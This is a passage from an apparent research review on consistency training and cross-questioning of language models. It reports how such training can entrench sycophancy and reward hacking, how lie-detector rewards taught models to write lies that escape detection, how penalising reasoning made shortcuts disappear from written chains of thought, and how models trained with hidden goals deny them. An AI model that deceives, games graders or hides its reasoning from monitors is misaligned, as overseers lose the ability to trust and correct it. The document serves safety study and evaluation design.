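Rentschler and Roberts think the model exploited the evaluator's tendency to say yes. If so, a questioner might catch the problem by also asking "Is the answer wrong?" in a separate conversation and seeing whether the evaluator says yes again. They didn't test this, and a model could still learn to write answers that get a yes to the first question and a no to the second.

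Another option is to keep training the judge as the answerer changes. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) trained a judge to distinguish reference answers from a model's own, and rewarded the model when the judge mistook its answers for references. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, this worked as well as rewarding correct answers directly, provided the judge was capable enough. But the method needs a reference answer for every training problem, and it doesn't train the judge to avoid contradictions.

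### A stable preference for long answers

A judge that always prefers the longer of two answers would pass all three consistency checks. Reversing the order of the answers doesn't change which is longer, preferences based on length can't form a cycle, and scores based on length would match the judge's choices.

Real judges may have a weaker version of this bias. Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, but only 57% when they held all summaries to about a tenth of their articles' length. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can include more of the important facts. On a benchmark of general questions, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts (below 0.011 for all 21 judges), though they used only one set of instructions.

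Even a judge's small preference for longer answers can affect a model trained on its verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained two models on preferences from their more consistent scoring method and compared them with models trained on ordinary 5-point scores. In tests judged by GPT-4o, the new method raised the win rates by 3.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Correcting for length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, which suggests that more than half of the improvement came from longer answers.

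A questioner could look for this bias by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and checking whether its score rises. The checker would have to confirm that the padding adds nothing, which is harder than reversing the order of two answers.

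## Evidence that consistency training can entrench errors

Pres and colleagues make the broadest case for training models to be consistent. Developers usually train a model on one response at a time, by giving it a good answer to copy or by scoring the answer it gives. Some faults, such as flattering users or learning a fact but not what follows from it, survive this training because no single response reveals them. These faults remain even though developers have trained more than thirty models at the scale of GPT-4 and have nearly run out of public text.

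Pres and colleagues therefore propose adding a second term to training:

ordinary objective + λ × consistency score

The score is 0 if a set of answers satisfies the rule and −1 if it doesn't, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. In one example, developers teach a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then deny that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, but ordinary training on the first statement may leave its answer about the second unchanged.

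They give two practical reasons for optimism. First, judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a correct one, so models can do much of the checking. Second, training on some kinds of consistency might carry over to others, much as models trained to follow some instructions learned to follow new ones. They also suggest using a model as a kind of questioner. Developers would reward it for writing prompts that make it break its own rules, then retrain it on those prompts. Their support comes from earlier studies of particular faults, so they are still only predicting that consistency will generalise.

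Pres and colleagues don't want perfect consistency, because it could make a model rigid. They also want to keep the ordinary training objective, or at least limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour, because a model can satisfy a consistency rule with useless answers. Most of the failures below come from training that relies on the model's own answers and has few other constraints.

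### Rewarding the majority answer

R-Zero rewards its answerer for matching its own most common answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, argue briefly that this reward eventually makes a model give the same answer every time.

Let p be the probability of the answer that is most common at the start. Only that answer earns a reward, so a small training step changes the logarithm of p by about

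η × p × ‖g‖²

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of log p, which points in the direction that raises log p fastest. None of the three factors can be negative, so p never falls. In the simplified model, where each possible answer has its own adjustable number, g is zero only when p is 1, so p keeps rising towards 1. The argument doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it applies equally to a false one.

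He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula that makes it easy to work through a case. If one round of training went as far as it could, the new probability would be

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the round. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1904 60% of the time, and gives the correct date, 1894, the other 40%. With β set to 1, each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by about 2.72. The table compares rewarding the majority answer with rewarding the correct one.

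| Rounds of training | Chance of the right date, majority rewarded | Chance of the right date, correct answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.0% |

Over the same five rounds of majority training, the chance that two of the model's answers agree rises from 52% to 99%, so training would look very successful to anyone who measured only consistency.

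The right answer, 1894, can occasionally win by luck. If the model answers each question 32 times, 1904 initially gets more votes about 84% of the time and 1894 about 9%, with ties making up the rest. An early run of lucky votes could put 1894 ahead, but this becomes less likely as 1904 gains probability. The convergence proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes.

Majority training can still raise average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on seven out of ten questions and 40% of the time on the other three, and whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now always gets the last three questions wrong.

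### Early gains and later collapse

Real training shows similar early gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with the majority answer among 32 of its own solutions to each problem. They tested it on competition problems outside its training data. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of them, the peak was about as high as with training on the correct answers.

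The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training on correct answers, peaked after around 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. At its peak, the model reached 75% of the final performance of the version trained on correct answers. The reward for agreement jumped as accuracy fell. When the researchers read the model's solutions, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the reward for agreement even when the answer is wrong.

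This collapse in accuracy is worse than the simple argument predicts. If the model settled on its most common answer to each question, accuracy would level off. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, so training can teach it to give the same answer to all of them.

He et al. found the same rise and fall in accuracy in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tried five rewards, one for agreement between answers and four for the model's confidence in a single answer. Changing the training settings mostly affected how soon accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Some rewards also had their own side effects. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution taught the model to write very short solutions, because every added word lowers that probability. Rewards based on average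 confidence per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Rewarding wrong answers on one problem doesn't always harm a model's performance on others. When He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions, it learned to answer two other problems correctly. They chose those two from problems where the model's most confident solutions were usually right, so greater confidence was likely to help. This may partly explain why R-Zero's answerer kept improving for a while as its majority labels became less accurate.

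### Keeping other answers available

If the model stops giving the right answer, sampling more answers won't find it. One response is to reward exploration, meaning anything in training that keeps the model's answers varied. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong exploration has to be in a simplified model of training on one question.

They found two thresholds for the strength of exploration. Below the lower one, the model always ends up favouring a single answer. Above the upper one, its answers stay spread out. Between the two, the outcome depends on the model's initial probabilities. For a simple reward for agreement and exploration that pulls the probabilities of n answers towards equality, the thresholds are 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.10 and about 0.28 with 10 possible answers.

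Another form of exploration gives a bonus for rare answers. Suppose 7 of 8 answers agree. Each of the seven earns 1 for matching the majority, plus a bonus of c × log(8/7), while the eighth earns only a bonus of c × log 8. The eighth earns more than the others if c × log 7 is greater than 1, which requires c to be above about 0.51. With a smaller c, training moves a nearly unanimous model closer to unanimity.

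Hwang and Hwang tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and 128 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. A problem counted as collapsed if at least 95% of the model's answers to it were the same. The table shows results after 200 training steps, with c set to 0.6.

| | Before training | Majority reward | Majority reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
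| Problems that collapsed | – | 66% to 79% | 0% to 2% |
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model picks a right answer from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available, but it made the model much less likely to give the right answer on a single attempt. On these problems, the separate model did best when it chose from the untrained model's answers, and did worse after either kind of training. The point at which the bonus was added also mattered, since 62% to 77% of problems still collapsed when it was added after the step that rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

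More exploration would not correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang proved that, in their simplified model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. If 1904 starts ahead of 1894, its lead can shrink from 60–40 to 51–49, but it stays ahead. To reverse the ranking, training needs information that distinguishes the two answers, such as a verifier's rejection of 1904. The proof covers one question at a time. In another of their tests, training on many questions together did change which answer led, though nothing in that process favours correct answers.

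### When the consistent behaviour is bad

Consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on 108 models, each deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: four versions of Llama 3.1, plus Gemma 2, Mistral and GPT-OSS-20B.

- Sycophancy. The model learned to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and then also confirmed wrong ones, such as the claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).
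- Reward hacking. The model learned tricks such as writing code that passes only the known tests, or choosing a lenient grader.
- Emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow fault, such as giving risky financial advice, made the model behave badly on other subjects too.
- Spurious correlation. The model learned to judge restaurant reviews partly by an irrelevant clue, such as whether they mentioned the ambience.

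Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of them used the model's own answers as training data:

- picking the answer the model considered most probable out of three
- producing three answers by different sampling methods and having a separate model pick one
- answering in three formats and keeping the plain answer only if it agreed with at least one of the others
- having the model revise its own draft
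- having the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and attaching the score

The remaining two were output training and activation consistency training, which Shah and colleagues used against jailbreaks. Here the prompts contained a misleading cue instead of a jailbreak.

The table shows how often each fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for those two methods.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less common, all methods | Change after activation training | Change after output training |
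|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training therefore reduced two of the faults, usually increased sycophancy, and had no overall effect on the fourth. The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes, because results varied a lot between runs and some averages differ between sections of the paper. The paper also gives a total of 602 runs, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682.

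### Why sycophancy grew and reward hacking shrank

Africa and Mani suspect that the difference arises because sycophancy is more stable than reward hacking. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. The training answers written by two sizes of Llama differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. If so, consistency training would strengthen the stable behaviour and weaken the variable one. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after the fact and covers only two faults.

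In a control experiment, the model trained on its single most likely answer to each prompt, with no comparing, choosing or revising. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points on average, so ordinary training on the model's own output may explain much of that improvement. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points in the control, but rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on its most probable answer out of three, and by 7.8 points when it revised its drafts. Choosing or revising answers therefore seems to encourage sycophancy.

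Consistency itself may not be the cause of these changes. When an outside reward model picked the training answers, sycophancy also rose and the other two faults fell. Africa and Mani usually found little relationship between how high an answer scored and how misaligned it was. On reward hacking, generating one answer worked about as well as choosing the best of up to 16. They conclude that the general style and content of the training answers matter more than which candidate is chosen, but say the full cause is still unknown.

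Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama, which had not yet learned to act as assistants, but fell by 0.2 points in the versions that developers had already trained with human feedback. Earlier studies had found that activation and output training reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. This training teaches a model to copy the answers it gives when the misleading cue is absent, which were usually honest in those studies but often sycophantic in Africa and Mani's models.

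The results differed again in the two largest models, where emergent misalignment disappeared and reward hacking increased, but each condition was run only once. Compliance with harmful requests also rose on a separate test. The average score went from 0.003 to 0.113 out of 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Further fine-tuning of any kind might have had the same effect.

All four faults were artificial, and judge models graded many of the answers. Even so, developers can't assume that consistency training won't change a model's other behaviour.

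### Can related questions overturn a wrong majority?

None of these experiments trained a model on contradictions between logically related answers. This matters because a related question draws on another of the model's beliefs, while repeating the same question shows only which answer is more common.

Suppose the bridge was the first at its site. In separate conversations, a questioner asks when it opened and whether the site had a bridge in 1900. The model still gives the wrong date, 1904, 60% of the time and the right date, 1894, 40% of the time, but it correctly answers "yes" to the second question 90% of the time. Its answers are consistent when it gives 1894 and "yes", which happens 36% of the time, or 1904 and "no", which happens 6% of the time. If developers train it only on consistent pairs, about 86% of those pairs will contain the right date, because the model's answer about 1900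 usually conflicts with the wrong one.

Training on consistent pairs can also make the model less accurate. If the model wrongly says "no" 90% of the time, about 93% of the consistent pairs contain the wrong date. The training helps on balance only if the second answer is right more than 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards agreement has the same threshold in this simple case, if both answers can change. It reinforces the more firmly held belief, whether or not that belief is true.

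Several weak beliefs can outweigh a stronger one. If the model answers each of three related questions correctly only 55% of the time, about 55% of the fully consistent sets contain the right date. Only about 12% of all sets would be consistent enough to keep, so collecting them would take a lot of sampling. The method also requires the errors to be independent. A model that has confused the bridge with another that opened in 1904 will probably get the related questions wrong too, as ChatGPT did when it described an octahedron as if it were a cube.

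Hwang and Hwang's proof doesn't rule out corrections of this kind, because logical checks can favor some answers over others. For example, one date can fit the model's other beliefs better than another. Related questions would also expose the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, since a model that answers "12" to both 7 + 5 and 7 + 6 contradicts itself.

The closest evidence is mixed. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to agree with related ones, accuracy rose with some checks and fell with others. They did not use a trained questioner. Such a questioner would at least look for conflicts between the model's beliefs, where another belief might correct a wrong majority.

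### What helps

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks, which developers can detect with a small set of problems whose answers they know. This keeps the early gains but doesn't produce further ones. The test set also has to cover the fault developers are worried about, since maths problems won't show whether a model is becoming more sycophantic.

Known answers can also be used during training, as Pres and colleagues recommend. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, showing the evaluator the correct answer on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent collapse. Africa and Mani tried a related approach without correct answers, replacing a quarter or half of the training labels with answers from a version of Llama that they had not trained to misbehave. Reward hacking fell further with labels from a model of the same size but fell less with labels from a much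 larger one, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better source of labels.

He et al. found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. They recommend using small sets to adapt a model to the specific problems it is about to solve. But avoiding collapse doesn't mean that the model corrects those wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues reward consistency within each solution. The reward is higher if the intermediate steps already point to the solution's own final answer rather than to answers from other attempts. On MMLU, an average of 82% of the steps in correct solutions pointed to their own final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. In their training runs, this reward stayed more accurate than majority voting, but the gains in the model's own accuracy were small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on a standard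 maths test, compared with 67.8% after training with majority voting. The researchers made only one pass through the training data.

He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Combining a set of numbers to reach a target may be hard, for example, but a program can check the result instantly. In an early test of this idea, the model kept improving without the usual collapse, but most historical facts and moral judgements can't be checked in this way.

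For faults like sycophancy, Africa and Mani advise developers to correct them before consistency training begins, and to test the model again afterwards.

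## Evidence on whether training pressure produces honesty or evasion

If training penalises a model each time a questioner catches it in a contradiction, the model can avoid the penalty by answering truthfully or by giving false answers that the questioner doesn't catch. The closest experiments penalise detected lies or shortcuts rather than contradictions, so they are evidence only by analogy.

### Rewarding lies that escape detection

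*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a faulty filter has led an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable material to children. The company's finance chief asks the app's AI model whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

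An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the background facts. The lie detector was a small classifier, trained on the 5% of examples set aside for that purpose. It used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of an answer and didn't compare the answer with the facts.

The experiment simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, and expensive labellers, who always spot one. The cheap labellers compared the two answers in each example, and the detector sent suspicious answers to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a value of 2, the truth a value of 1 and a detected lie a value of −1. The labellers usually preferred the answer with the higher value, choosing an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on these preferences.

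The best strategy is therefore to lie without getting caught. But a model that can't tell which lies will escape has little reason to try. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The expected value of lying is higher than the value of telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The table shows how often three trained models lied on 100 test prompts.

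| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 15% |

With a detector that catches 57% of lies, a lie is worth only 0.29 on average. The model lied anyway because it had learned to write lies that the detector missed. It did this through wording alone, because the detector always ran on the original model's activations, not those of the model in training.

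### What decided between honesty and evasion

Cundy and Gleave identified three factors that affect whether training with a lie detector produces honesty or evasion: how many lies the detector catches, how much the model can experiment during training, and how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Under reinforcement learning, the great majority of the model's answers were lies when the detector's catch rate was below about 70%, but models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all rarely lied when it was above 90%.

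Part of the reason is that a separate reward model has to learn the labellers' preferences before it can score new answers. If few lies escape the detector, the reward model has too few examples to learn what they have in common. Successful lies would still score higher, but the model doesn't learn to tell them. When the researchers gave the reward model the exact values instead of preferences, the detector had to catch more lies to keep the model honest. More capable systems might therefore need better detectors, but detectors also improved with model size, and it is unclear which effect would be larger.

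For a questioner and checker, the catch rate is the share of false answers that lead to a flagged contradiction. If the questioner draws out a contradiction for 80% of false answers and the checker flags 90% of those contradictions, together they catch 72%. They always miss a false answer that fits everything else the model says. When Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT cross-examine itself, it caught 71% to 77% of false claims. That rate would be close to the tipping point in this experiment, though the tipping point probably differs between datasets.

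The amount of lying also depended on whether the model could try out its own answers during training. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each prompt and received a score for each, so it could learn which lies worked. Direct preference optimization used only the dataset's existing pairs of answers. With that method, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates. The model seems to have learned that labellers sometimes preferred lies, but not how to get its own lies past the detector.

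Training the answerer on a fixed set of contradictions gives it little chance to experiment with its replies, while rewarding every reply in which live questioning finds no contradiction gives it far more. A questioner that keeps training might detect the answerer's new lies as they appear, but Cundy and Gleave kept their detector fixed, so their results don't show whether continued training would work.

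The last factor was a penalty for drifting from the model's behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning, when it still answered mostly honestly. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed one template, in which the model said it was responding with caution and continued "Initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the penalty made much less difference.

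The same penalty could keep an answerer close to an honest starting point, but it would also preserve any false beliefs the answerer started with. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the penalty would be practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models are using weaker and weaker versions of it.

In a cheaper version of the experiment, the detector's alarm counted as proof of a lie, so truthful answers that set it off also received −1. Lying became more common again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, perhaps because the model learned from false alarms which wordings to avoid. If this preliminary result holds up, a checker that often flags consistent answers could also train an answerer to avoid certain phrases instead of falsehoods.

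These results all come from one dataset with simulated labellers, and a reader could identify the lies from the prompt. Most false answers about the wider world are harder to identify.

### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

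According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that only counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

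In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result as a reason for Google not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training. OpenAI found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage, and has kept its policy against grading reasoning.

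The amount of training pressure may explain why results differ. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, added a monitor of the models' reasoning to the reward. Under light training pressure, this made the models more capable and better behaved, but Cundy and Gleave note that the models' reasoning also changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

Consistency training could have a similar effect. If the checker reads the answerer's reasoning, the answerer can avoid a penalty by leaving out facts that conflict with its answer. Checking only the final answers would remove that incentive, but the answerer could still learn to give false answers that agree with each other.

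### Questioning models that hide a goal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions can expose a lie that the text alone doesn't reveal. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One invented citations when answering questions about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have, then compared its false denials with its honest ones.

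After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". A probe scored the model's activations for signs of lying in both versions. For five of the eight models, the difference between the two scores separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing. The method did less well on two models with goals related to gender (0.81 and 0.83) and barely worked on a model that deliberately underperformed at maths (0.63).

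A simpler method did about as well as the probe without reading activations. It compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as replies to the question about truthfulness. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908. A questioner with access to these probabilities might therefore detect a lie even when the model's most likely reply is another denial.

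The probe's success also depended on the type of user asking. One model steered customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only when its instructions described them as business users. When a business user asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged about 2% of its honest ones. When a free user asked, it caught only 2% of the denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users.

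The maths model showed a similar pattern. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour. A questioner may therefore have to recreate the circumstances in which a model misbehaves before asking about them.

Another of their tests was closer to a consistency check. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to give a different answer. The change is a contradiction between conversations, but it doesn't show whether the model came to believe the new answer or gave it while believing it was false. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the probe and the yes-or-no probabilities distinguished nearly perfectly between answers that matched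 the model's original belief and answers that didn't.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, similarly reports that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions.

These results are encouraging for questioning as a test, but they provide little evidence about the effects of training, because nobody had trained the eight models to defeat the probe or the question about truthfulness. The researchers also kept only the lies that a separate monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, and the honest denials that the monitor didn't flag. This made the labels more reliable but may have left out harder cases.

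### Training on contradictions or holding them back

A developer whose questioner finds contradictions can train the answerer on them or keep the questioner as an independent test.

The best argument for training is that it can remove real errors. Minervini and Riedel's networks became more accurate on the kinds of cases where they had contradicted themselves. Cundy and Gleave trained a model by reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 95% of lies. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the original Llama, though an earlier stage of fine-tuning may account for part of the drop. A developer who never trains on contradictions may leave users with false answers that would have been easy to fix. Training is most attractive when the checks catch nearly all false answers and the developer can confirm the right answers.

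The best argument for keeping the questioner out of the answerer's training is that the test results stay easier to interpret. After training against the questioner, a low contradiction rate could mean that the answerer is more truthful, that it has learned to "look consistent", as Christiano and colleagues feared, or that it gives the same wrong answers every time. Without that training, the answerer has had no direct reward for learning the test's weaknesses.

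There is some evidence that training teaches models to please whatever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. An answerer that behaved this way might give whatever answer it expected the checker to accept, even if it had a better one.

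Developers could combine the two approaches by training on some checks and holding others back. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a separate monitor in this way to see whether a model has adapted to the one used in training. Suppose an answerer contradicts itself on 20% of reworded questions and 20% of logically related ones, and a developer trains it only on the reworded ones. If the rate falls to 2% on reworded questions and 5% on logically related ones, the training has probably made the answerer more consistent in general, but it has not if the rate on logically related questions falls only to 19%.

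The second result wouldn't prove evasion, because the answerer may have learned only to handle rewording. But the developer would know that most of the problem remained. This works only if the developer holds back whole kinds of check, not just individual questions, because a trick that works on one reworded question will probably work on the next.

Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that a held-back check can be useful without being completely different from the one used in training. Many of their evasive model's lies scored just below the detector's alarm threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. Newly trained attackers can also serve as a held-back check, as they did when Shah and colleagues compared defences.

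Held-back checks can still influence training indirectly. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all contradict themselves 10% of the time and tests each on 200 held-back questions. The best one will contradict itself on about 6% of them by luck, so the developer needs new questions to measure its true rate. If the models do differ, choosing the one with the lowest rate can also favour a model that is better at evasion. The test becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose a model.

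Developers can also train against a check by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer who wants to keep a questioner independent would have to make sure that its questions and verdicts never reach the training process.

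Even a well-protected test can give misleading results if the answerer recognises it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has affected the results of some alignment tests. An answerer might be more careful with a series of odd, closely related questions than with the same questions from ordinary users. The test is harder to recognise if each question appears in a separate conversation and is worded as a user would word it. These precautions don't help if the answerer's false answers already agree on every check, including the ones held back.
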